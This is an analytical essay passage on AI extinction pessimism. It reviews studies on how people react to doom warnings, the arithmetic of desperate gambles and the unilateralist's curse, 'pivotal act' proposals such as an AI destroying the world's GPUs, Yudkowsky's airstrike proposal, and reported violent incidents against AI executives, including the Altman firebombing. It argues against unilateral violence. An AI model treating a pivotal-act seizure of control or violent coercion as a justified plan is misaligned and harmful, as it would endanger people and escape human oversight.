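Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet's team measured five things separately: how near people think the end is, whether they think humans will cause it, whether they think a divine or supernatural force will, how much personal control they feel they have over it, and how they feel about it. Two people who both expect the end in ten years can differ on the other four. For example, a religious believer may think God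 has fixed the date and look forward to it, while an AI pessimist may think companies are bringing it about and dread it.

People who expected the end in their lifetime did not seem resigned. Billet told DW that they tended to see global risks such as climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe and "want to take costly action to stop them". PsyPost reported that his team had called it incomplete to assume that such people will simply give up on the future.

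This counts against the simplest version of the critics' worry, that expecting the end is enough to make people stop trying. But a survey like this one cannot show causation. Anxious people may be more likely both to expect the end and to want something done about it. It is also easier to want action that requires sacrifice than to take it. The separate measure of control may matter most for AI, because two people with the same p(doom) can differ greatly in how much influence they feel they have over what happens.

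Many people seem to feel they have little influence over AI even without hearing about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups and a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents saw technological change and AI as something that happens to them, and 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. If people already feel shut out of decisions about AI, pessimists are not the only source of their helplessness, but a warning that gives them nothing to do could make it worse.

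### What people do with warnings about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, but came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

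The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six make people more willing to act. The researchers want to mobilise the public, so they have good reason to prefer messages about jobs. But the ranking can't show whether hearing about extinction makes people less active than hearing nothing, so it isn't evidence that such messages make people give up.

Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the result with terror management theory, the idea that people defend themselves against reminders of death by rejecting the message. Research on fear appeals offers little support for this. Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed 248 samples, 89 of which involved messages that mentioned death. They tested three predictions from the theory about such messages, and none held up. A simpler explanation is that most people can imagine losing a job or worrying about a child,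 but few can imagine the end of humanity.

Even the jobs theme did not easily lead to political action, though not because people had despaired. In focus groups, they cared a great deal about losing work to AI but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, and didn't think of job loss as something to take to a politician.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested another worry, that dramatic warnings make people less concerned about harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, which had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Concern about present problems such as discrimination and job loss stayed high after people saw the warnings. This is some evidence that the warnings did not make people stop caring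 about AI altogether, though people can be concerned about a problem without acting on it.

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to presenting the pessimists' full argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

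Fear and the priority people gave the problem rose together. If higher estimates had made people fatalistic, some of them might have stopped calling it a priority. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has no comparison group, Soares is one of its two authors, and the audience had chosen to hear him. The survey also covered what should be a priority, not whether anyone could succeed or whether the respondent planned to help, so respondents may have thought that the world ought to deal with AI while feeling sure that it wouldn't.

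The event mostly affected newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found little change among AI experts who read articles about AI safety. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to show that the articles had any effect. So a pessimist's speech is more likely to alarm a newcomer than to demoralise a researcher who already knows the arguments.

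Nearly half the Americans in the Politico poll favoured a pause, which suggests that at least some of them think something could help. But supporting a pause in a poll takes only a few seconds, and people can support one without expecting it to happen.

### Despair and effort

People who work on AI risk have described distress, such as Yudkowsky's burnout and the loss of motivation that a researcher reported to Ladish. These accounts of how people felt don't measure how much work was lost.

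Despair and inaction are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each also occurs alone. A researcher may cry at her desk and still finish the experiment, while a voter who has dismissed the warnings as nonsense may feel cheerful and do nothing. Someone who looks only for despair will wrongly count the researcher as having given up and miss the voter's inaction.

Distress is still bad for the people who suffer it, and it may gradually reduce their effort through poor sleep, worse judgement or an earlier exit from the field. Experiments that last a few minutes would miss these gradual effects.

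Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people in AI safety are unusually able to hear about extinction and keep working effectively. They say that early warnings moved them to act, too. If they are right, campaigners are poor judges of how their message will affect others, because they themselves responded well to it.

In a better test, researchers would give some people a warning about extinction with a credible remedy, others the same warning without a remedy, and a third group no warning. Months later, they would check who had written to a politician, joined a campaign or gone to work on the problem. None of the AI studies described here did this. Their results, together with the health experiments, suggest that fear alone rarely makes people give up, and that a message is more likely to fail when it offers no remedy they believe in.

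## Do hopeless odds justify desperate gambles?

A pessimist who keeps working can still make bad choices. If every ordinary plan will probably fail, a plan that usually makes matters worse but occasionally succeeds may look like the best one left. Critics fear this reasoning, but it is hard to dismiss because it is sometimes right.

### Why a losing side takes risks

When an ice hockey team is a goal down with a minute or two left, the coach often replaces the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Opponents then score into the empty net more often than the trailing team equalises. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and an equaliser would keep the team in the game. This is a high-variance strategy, a plan with a wider spread of outcomes, both better and worse, than the ordinary one.

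Extinction looks similar. If humanity will die out unless AI safety work reaches a certain level, falling far short is no worse than just missing it. A pessimist may therefore want the plan with the best chance of a very good result, even if that plan does badly on average.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In it, each plan gets a score for how well it turns out, and humanity survives only if the score reaches 2. The ordinary plan's score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The gamble has a lower average, −1, but a larger standard deviation, 2.

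The ordinary plan succeeds only if its result is two standard deviations above its average, which happens 2.3% of the time. The gamble has a lower average, −1, so its result must be three points above average to reach 2. Because its standard deviation is larger, three points is only 1.5 standard deviations, and it succeeds 6.7% of the time. Someone who accepts these numbers and cares only about survival should gamble, because the gamble, though worse on average, nearly triples humanity's chances.

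### How sure would a gambler have to be?

A pessimist has only her own judgement that humanity is losing, whereas a hockey coach can read the scoreboard. The gamble does harm if she is wrong. If survival actually needs a score of only 0.5, the ordinary plan would succeed 30.9% of the time and the gamble 22.7%.

If she thinks the true threshold is either 2 or 0.5, her best choice depends on how confident she is in the pessimistic figure.

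| Her confidence that the threshold is 2 | Ordinary plan succeeds | Gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.6% | 14.7% |
| 65% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| 95% | 3.7% | 7.5% |

The gamble is worth taking only if she is more than about 65% sure of the pessimistic case. Someone who thinks that case only slightly more likely than not should stick to the ordinary plan. A person who thinks humanity will probably survive, as the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey does, should want less variance, just as a hockey team with a lead keeps its goalkeeper on the ice.

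The table also shows that, at 80% confidence, the ordinary plan has an 8.0% chance of success, more than three quarters of which comes from the scenario in which the pessimist is mistaken. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2022 "death with dignity" post argued that effort achieves most if the gloomy model is wrong and the real odds are closer to even, so a pessimist should plan for that case more than its probability alone suggests. She may overlook it if she scores her plans by the log-odds they add in each scenario, because doubling the odds then counts the same in every scenario.

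Ladish's advice to "play to your outs", which he took from card games, has the same problem. One commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* imagined a player whose best hope is that the next few turns will go less badly than she expects. She would do worse with almost any dramatic bid for victory than with ordinary sensible play.

The 65% figure comes from invented numbers, and small changes to them can remove the gamble's advantage. If the gamble's average score were −2 instead of −1, it would reach the threshold of 2 just as rarely as the ordinary plan, so even someone certain of the pessimistic case would gain nothing from it. Or if the gamble's 6.7% depends on a convenient assumption that has a one-in-three chance of being true, the real figure is 2.2%, slightly below that of the ordinary plan. Desperate people are likely to make errors of this size, since nobody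 has a record of past attempts to save the world from which to estimate the spread of scores.

The example also counts only survival. When a coach's gamble fails, the team loses a game it would probably have lost anyway. But even if all the numbers above are right, the plan has a more than 93% chance of failing. If it fails, any harm it did to people will have spoiled some of the time they had left.

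### When many people can act alone

Thousands of people worry about AI, and many of them could do something drastic without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Even if all the members want only the common good, the group acts more often than it should when each follows her own judgement, because any one person who overestimates the action's value enough will go ahead.

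Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts with a similar problem at auctions. The winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, when only one person is willing to take a drastic step, the others' reluctance is evidence that she has misjudged it.

Suppose ten people could each carry out a harmful act, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that it would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 40%. With fifty people it is about 92%. If six of the ten had to agree first, the chance would fall to about three in a million.

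Real errors are seldom independent. People in a small movement read the same essays and talk to the same friends. If all ten always made the same mistake together, one person's veto would add no protection, and the risk would be 5% whether the act required one of them to agree or six. A committee of like-minded people is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if their errors were independent, and asking someone who disagrees about AI would be a better one.

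Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be more willing to hold back than they would be on their own judgement alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not clearly support the principle, as the three philosophers themselves concede. The concession is serious because scientists and reformers have often done good by ignoring the people around them. But other scientists can correct a wrong theory, whereas nobody can undo a war or the release of a dangerous AI system. The case for holding back is strongest when the action is irreversible and a mistake would harm other people.

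Commenters on Ladish's post also worried about how many people might act on it. One imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, and expected them to work at cross-purposes much of the time. Another said that a plan that does huge damage is far easier to devise than one that solves the problem. That commenter expected the post to do most readers good, and worried only that a few readers responding badly could be enough to do serious harm. Someone replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. This is limited comfort, since that attack killed more than a dozen people.

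### Yudkowsky's warning against unethical plans

Yudkowsky foresaw that readers of his 2022 post might conclude that hopeless odds justify desperate gambles, and he argued against it. He warned against piling up convenient assumptions, which rules out many long shots. Bensinger added in a comment that a good plan should instead work across a wide range of possible situations, and that if it needs a miracle, it should need only one, which should be unusually likely.

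Yudkowsky also warned against breaking ethical rules in the hope of saving the world. One commenter replied that people should adopt rule-breaking strategies if these improved the odds by even one in 100,000. Another reader, who had understood the post differently, answered that most people misjudge such tiny improvements and often mistake a loss for a gain. On this view, a person's feeling that they have found an exception is a sign that they have misjudged the odds.

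The arithmetic supports that reader. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by one in 100,000 if its author has judged it correctly and lowers it by the same amount if she hasn't. She should go ahead only if she judges such plans correctly more than half the time. If a mistake would do ten times as much harm as a success would do good, she has to be right more than about 91% of the time. Hardly anyone has had enough practice at preventing global catastrophes to know whether their judgement is that reliable.

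The same commenter suggested ways to buy time, including large-scale propaganda, halting the supply of computer chips indefinitely and shunning people who work on making AI more capable. Yudkowsky asked how likely these were to work, and whether the world would survive even if they bought three or six more years. The commenter admitted the odds were low. Yudkowsky then summed up the plan as doing something bad after which everyone would almost certainly die anyway. He wrote that the "surviving worlds aren't the ones with unethical plans" that look hopeless. He thought such plans only hurt the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a lucky break.

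His argument is practical as well as moral. If humanity does get a real chance, the people trying to use it will need governments, companies and the public to trust them. A desperate act probably wouldn't work, and it would damage trust in everyone else who worries about AI. This changes the comparison between the two plans, because the gamble in the invented example didn't affect the ordinary plan's chances, while in reality one person's gamble can ruin the ordinary plans of thousands.

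Yudkowsky had given a more general reason in an older essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, which describes "black swan bets", choices that seem to pay off until a single unexpected disaster cancels all the benefits. For example, someone who breaks a moral rule whenever it seems useful might gain a little 99 times out of 100 and lose 200 times as much the other time. She loses on average, but she has about a 60% chance of getting through her first fifty attempts without a disaster and concluding from experience that the rule was unnecessary.

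The warning depends on a claim about how often people misjudge such plans, so someone who believes her own judgement is exceptional may think the warning doesn't apply to her. Yudkowsky knew that a warning would not reach everyone. He wrote that people who overhear a frank discussion of doom "may then do unhelpful things", but he still thought talking plainly gave humanity a better chance than silence.

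Ladish asked himself whether his advice encouraged crazy or violent plans. He said it didn't, because most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work". A commenter thought this missed the harder case, a plan that would be sensible if some hidden assumption were true. For example, someone could assume that no one else on Earth will think of anything better, without ever questioning it.

### Pivotal acts

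Some gambles that pessimists have discussed need far more power than any individual has. Yudkowsky has argued that the first group to build a powerful AI it can control would have to use it to stop everyone else from building one that nobody can control. He calls such a step a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips used to train large models. He has said that he does not recommend this and uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

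Such a plan could have a very wide range of outcomes. The group would first have to build the sort of system that pessimists fear most. The system would then have to carry out a huge task without doing something worse, and rival companies and armies would have to fail to stop it. If each of these three conditions had an even chance of being met, the plan would work one time in eight.

In April 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a company's plan to shut down its rivals by force does harm long before anyone has the AI to carry it out. The rivals have good reason to hurry, refuse to cooperate or strike first. The company's own staff may also stop trusting each other, because many of them would not want to take part. Critch thought people were wrong to infer that, because the world may need to reach a state in which nobody builds uncontrollable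 AI, one team has to bring it about alone. Researchers could demonstrate the danger, for example, and governments could then use their ordinary powers to contain it.

Defenders reply that slower, shared methods may not arrive in time. They argue that if a single careless company can kill everyone, something has to stop every careless company, and they see no weaker measure that would. They also say the term covers gentler acts than destroying other people's property. Using AI to help scientists raise human intelligence, so that people could solve alignment themselves, might count.

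Critch's objection is strongest against a private plan, because a company would lose trust whether it announced the plan or was found out. The objection is weaker against a project that many governments had openly approved, because the countries that might otherwise have felt threatened would have had a say. MIRI's proposed international halt aims at much the same outcome as a pivotal act, but it would use treaties and would not require anyone to build the dangerous AI first.

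### Joining the race in order to win it

Fear of AI has also helped to start AI companies. The reasoning is that someone will build superhuman AI regardless, so it should be people who take the danger seriously. If a careless rival would probably kill everyone, even a modest chance of building it first and safely seems worth pursuing.

Suppose the leading AI developers have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new company joins the race. A careful newcomer would have a 40% chance of causing one if it won, but its arrival would make the others hurry, raising their risk to 70%. Joining then reduces the overall danger only if the newcomer has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. No more than two companies can have that good a chance in the same race, so if five each believed they did, at least three would be wrong.

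Joining the race therefore resembles the harmful act in the unilateralist's curse. Founders don't need anyone else's permission, and the people who start companies are likely to be those who think most highly of their own carefulness and ability. Even if they are all sincere, more companies join the race than should.

Defenders have good replies. A company at the frontier can study the most capable systems, which outsiders often cannot do, and it can show that safety measures are practical. Governments also listen to it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, politicians and rivals paid attention partly because he runs one of the leading companies. And if he is right that authoritarian states would carry on anyway, staying out of the race leaves it to people who worry less.

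Critics answer that the plan is less careful than it sounds. The companies expect to use AI to solve much of the alignment problem because they doubt that people can do it fast enough alone. Pessimists see this as another convenient assumption, since the AI would have to be capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust before anyone has solved it. People who make these plans, however, expect to check the work of each generation of AI before relying on it to help with the next. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that checking will still work once the systems are more capable than the people doing it.

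A similar gamble appeals to some people who are much less worried about extinction. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone alive today will die anyway unless we build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, which he considers the only plausible escape. He wants some safety measures but thinks people should worry less about extinction. A risky attempt to build such AI looks attractive to Decker because he sees ordinary life without it as the losing position, whereas Yudkowsky sees building it soon as the losing position. The argument for variance can therefore support either a rush or a halt, depending on what someone counts as losing. Decker's version also gives no weight to people who would have been born later, for whom extinction would be a loss even if everyone alive today were going to die anyway.

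### Risking nuclear war to enforce a ban

The most notorious of these proposals came from Yudkowsky. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a falling limit on the computing power anyone could use and a system to track every GPU sold.

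He wrote that governments enforcing it should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of GPUs. He also wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

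Many readers concluded that he wanted to start a nuclear war. He had not called for anyone to use nuclear weapons, and he proposed conventional airstrikes only as a last resort for governments. But he had asked governments to gamble by accepting a greater risk of the worst war in history in return for a smaller risk from AI.

Critics said this made sense only for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. One, who described himself as frightened of advanced AI, thought bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal and the plan was insane for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20%. A defender answered that a 10% or 20% chance might well be enough to justify it, and that critics needed to do the calculation.

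Suppose a full nuclear exchange would kill half of humanity, and only deaths count. Then cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies up to two extra points of nuclear risk. Someone who thinks a ban would cut extinction risk from AI from 10% to 5% should accept up to ten extra points of nuclear risk, so a ban that added one point would be easily justified. The defender is right that this doesn't require near-certainty of doom. But if the ban has only a one-in-ten chance of working, it reduces the AI risk by half a point on average, which justifies at most one extra point of nuclear risk.

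The same calculation shows how dangerous near-certainty can be. Someone who expects a ban to cut the risk from 99% to 49% would, by this reasoning, accept a ban that made nuclear war certain. Few people would trust their own forecast that far, and they would be right not to, because acting on a wrong one could kill billions of people. But counting only present deaths leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, and including them makes a larger nuclear risk easier to justify.

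Defenders also dispute how much risk the threat would add. It is meant to deter anyone from building the data centre, much as armed police help deter bank robberies. A country that says clearly in advance what it would attack may be safer than one that leaves its rivals guessing. Diplomacy and sanctions would come first. One commenter pointed out that Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a full war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what China or Russia would do, and historians still argue over whether the 1981 strike slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or sped it up.

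A commenter who criticized Yudkowsky's confidence still saw an important difference between his article and a desperate act. Someone who puts the chance of doom far higher than most experts do should be very cautious about acting alone on that estimate, the commenter wrote, but Yudkowsky was making a recommendation to governments, which would also hear from experts with less extreme estimates. His proposal therefore has some protection from the unilateralist's curse, because many people would have to share his mistake before it did any harm.

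That protection weakens once the treaty exists. A leader who receives a report of an unauthorised data centre could order an air strike alone and in a hurry, on intelligence that might be wrong. A treaty could require several governments to confirm the report before anyone attacked. But making a strike harder to order may also make a defiant country doubt that one would come.

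## What threats and attacks have been linked to fear of AI extinction?

Critics of AI pessimism also worry about what a frightened person might do on their own, and they point mainly to two men. Stop AI accused one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, of assaulting a colleague in November 2025 and warned that he might be dangerous. Prosecutors accuse the other, Daniel Moreno-Gama, of trying to kill Sam Altman in April 2026. Several other incidents often come up alongside these cases, although the people behind them had different or unknown motives.

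### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, partly because it fears human extinction and mass job loss. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, which PauseAI's rules would not allow, but Stop AI required them to stay nonviolent.

In a public statement in November 2025, Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The member he allegedly assaulted feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against people at companies trying to build superintelligence. By the group's account, other members met Kirchner later that day, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They expelled him, kept him away from the money and told the police about their fears.

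The group was still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not then consider him an immediate threat. The next morning, members found his home unlocked and no sign of him. The same day, someone called the police to report that a man was threatening to harm people at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. OpenAI told its staff there to stay inside, saying it had information that a man from Stop AI wanted to hurt employees. It also advised them to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Later that day, its security team told them it saw no sign of an active threat.

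Stop AI then issued its statement to warn anyone else who might be at risk. The group said Kirchner might be a danger to himself as well as others.

As late as July 2026, *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reported that the mysterious disappearance of a leading activist, apparently Kirchner, had raised fears of a violent campaign against technology companies and their computing infrastructure. It also reported that groups opposed to AI were worrying American security agencies.

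Almost everything known about the case comes from Kirchner's former colleagues and from OpenAI. The colleagues had reason to distance themselves from him, but also to keep quiet, because the episode embarrassed a group that had promised nonviolence. The assault they describe was over money. Their fear that he might attack AI companies was based on what he reportedly said and how he was behaving. Kirchner has given no public account of the events.

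### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on an outside gate and hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Authorities say he hit the building's glass doors with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). They also say he was carrying incendiary devices.

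Altman published a photo of his husband and their toddler that day. He wrote that he hoped the photo might dissuade the next person from attacking their house, whatever that person thought of him.

State and federal prosecutors are pursuing separate cases. The state case includes eight charges, two of them for attempted murder. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the house. Officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

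| Case | Main charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California | Attempted murder (two counts), attempted arson, attempted criminal threats, possession of an incendiary device | 19 years to life |
| Federal | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law can include a firebomb | Up to 10 years |

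Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, has called the incident a property crime at best. To convict him of attempted murder, prosecutors must prove that he meant to kill someone. The fire burned only the top of a gate, which is limited evidence of that intent, so prosecutors may have to rely heavily on what he wrote.

### The writings attributed to him

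When police arrested Moreno-Gama, they found a document on him that officials believe he wrote. Its author discussed the danger of AI to humanity and "our impending extinction", and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example".

In Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, prosecutors say the document's author claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman, and told Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. They say the document also listed executives, board members and investors at other AI companies.

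If the document is his, it is strong evidence that he feared extinction and linked that fear to killing. It doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was, or whether he believed killing an executive would prevent it. The remark about redemption suggests he also wanted to punish Altman or change Altman's mind. His lawyers have not yet had to respond to it at trial, where they could dispute that he wrote it or argue that it shows his state of mind during an illness.

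Before the attack, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, *The Last Invention*, according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. That case has nothing to do with AI, so some of his ideas about violence seem to have come from outside the debate about extinction.

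### The mental health dispute

Moreno-Gama's parents said shortly after his arrest that he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. Ward says he is autistic and was in an acute mental health crisis. She described him as "a kind, hard-working person" who had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). At the May hearing, the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation.

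Jenkins had already rejected this account, saying there was no evidence that he had mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". The FBI agent in charge called the attack planned and targeted, and the US attorney said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism.

In July the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets a judge suspend a criminal case while the accused gets treatment. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now being treated, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for the moment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

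The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person with psychosis can act carefully on false beliefs over several days, so evidence of planning doesn't rule it out. A diagnosis also doesn't settle whether he intended to kill, because someone who is seriously ill can still form that intent.

Police have also looked into whether he had help. A young woman phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, according to records obtained by the *San Francisco Chronicle* and cited in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and authorities have not said why. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of any plan could have made it.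 But if someone did help him, the attack would be harder to explain by his illness alone.

When ABC7 San Francisco reported on the case on 8 July, no court had ruled on the main allegations. The judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, where prosecutors would have to show enough evidence to justify a trial.

### His contacts with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server on Discord, an online chat service, about two years before the attack. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages. It says none of them explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". A critic of the group has called him an active member.

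Both descriptions could fit the same record. Anyone can join the server, and 34 messages in two years is roughly one every three weeks, very few for someone supposedly at the centre of a movement. But he stayed connected to the group for a long time, and PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he had posted in the weeks before the attack. He may also have read far more than he posted, which the total wouldn't show.

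His contact with Stop AI was shorter. The group says that earlier in 2026 he asked on its online forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him yes, and he stopped posting. The question suggests he was already thinking about violence, or at least about discussing it, but it doesn't show where the idea came from. Neither group is accused of helping him, and both condemned the attack.

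### Attacks with other or unknown motives

Three days before the firebomb, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman at night and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had recently won approval in his district. Duffy mentions the shooting in the same article as the attack on Altman, and both involve anger about AI. Whoever left the note may also have feared extinction, but the note doesn't show this, and people oppose data centres for many other reasons, including noise, electricity prices and water use.

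Someone also fired a gun near Altman's home a few days after the firebombing. Altman is one of the world's most famous executives and people dislike him for many reasons, so the location alone doesn't show that the two attacks had the same motive. Without evidence of why the person fired, or even that Altman was the target, the gunfire can't be counted as a result of AI pessimism.

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* described threats against people who work at AI companies. Such threats can frighten staff and their families even if nobody carries them out. They are evidence that staff face danger, but only weak evidence of what the people making them believe. Many threats are anonymous, and they may come from someone who fears extinction, someone who has lost work to a chatbot, or someone with a personal grudge.

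Some people who applauded the firebombing online also had other grievances. One Reddit user warned that such attacks would become more common if companies kept pushing AI and turning what it means to be human into a commodity. Someone could say that without believing AI might cause extinction. In recent years people have also vandalised robotaxis and delivery robots, which are unlikely targets for anyone whose main fear is superintelligence.

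### The "Zizian" killings

The deadliest cases linked to fear of AI are also the hardest to classify. They involve a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, whom outsiders call "Zizians". Authorities have connected people in or near the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania whose child was associated with the group, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two associates of the group who died in violent confrontations. Prosecutors have charged one associate with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent.

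The link to AI is indirect. Ziz and several others came from the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. Yudkowsky's writing helped create that community. Ziz took the danger from AI seriously and later fell out bitterly with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning.

People who link the violence to fear of AI argue that the group's members were willing to break ordinary rules because they believed the fate of the world was at stake. Those who doubt the link point to the group's other beliefs, which included an extreme form of veganism, unusual theories about the two halves of the brain, and a view of decision-making in which one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences. The group also regarded much of the AI safety community as an enemy.

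The victims are a stronger reason to doubt the connection, because none of them built AI. The landlord had been in a dispute with tenants over rent, and the agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop. Killing them could not have slowed AI, and no public evidence shows that the killers thought it would. Fear of AI may have helped bring some members together, and so may have been one distant cause among many, but that connection is much weaker than the one alleged in Moreno-Gama's case.

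### Hunger strikes and an office occupation

Other people who feared extinction took extreme steps that physically endangered only themselves. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop what they were doing immediately and repair the harm already done. He lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). Days after he began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The strikes drew press coverage, but neither company responded.

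When Reichstadter ended his strike, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". Despite this language, he had harmed nobody except himself during the month-long protest. He was already a committed protester before he took up AI, and had used similar methods for other causes. In 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks over climate change, and later spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion.

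Morgan says that he and Kirchner bonded over civil resistance and direct action. In April 2026, Stop AI said it had removed both men after "provocative statements regarding violence", but the assault it had described in 2025 involved only Kirchner.

On 10 August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours before they were removed. Occupying an office is a common form of civil disobedience, though it is usually illegal and can frighten the people who work there. The headline *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) makes the occupation sound like an assault. The students were protesting against AI in general, which doesn't show that they feared extinction.

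### How many cases are there?

A case should count only if someone allegedly used, attempted or threatened violence, and his own words or actions show that he feared extinction from AI. At least two cases meet this test, and the evidence is much stronger in one of them.

| Incident | Evidence of fear of extinction | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner, November 2025 | He co-founded a group that campaigns to prevent extinction | Yes, but the alleged assault was over money |
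| Firebomb at Altman's home, April 2026 | Writings attributed to the accused man | Yes |
| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 2026 | None established | No |
| Shooting in Indianapolis, April 2026 | None; the note opposed data centres | No |
| "Zizian" killings, 2022 to 2025 | Some members worried about AI, but none of the victims built it | No |
| Threats reported in July 2026 | Motives unclear | No |

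Moreno-Gama's case is the only one in which writings attributed to the accused directly connect fear of extinction with an attack on someone who builds AI. Nobody died in either case. The true number of cases could be higher, because companies and police keep many threats private and people who make threats may never explain why. It could also be lower, because neither set of allegations had been proven in court by July 2026.

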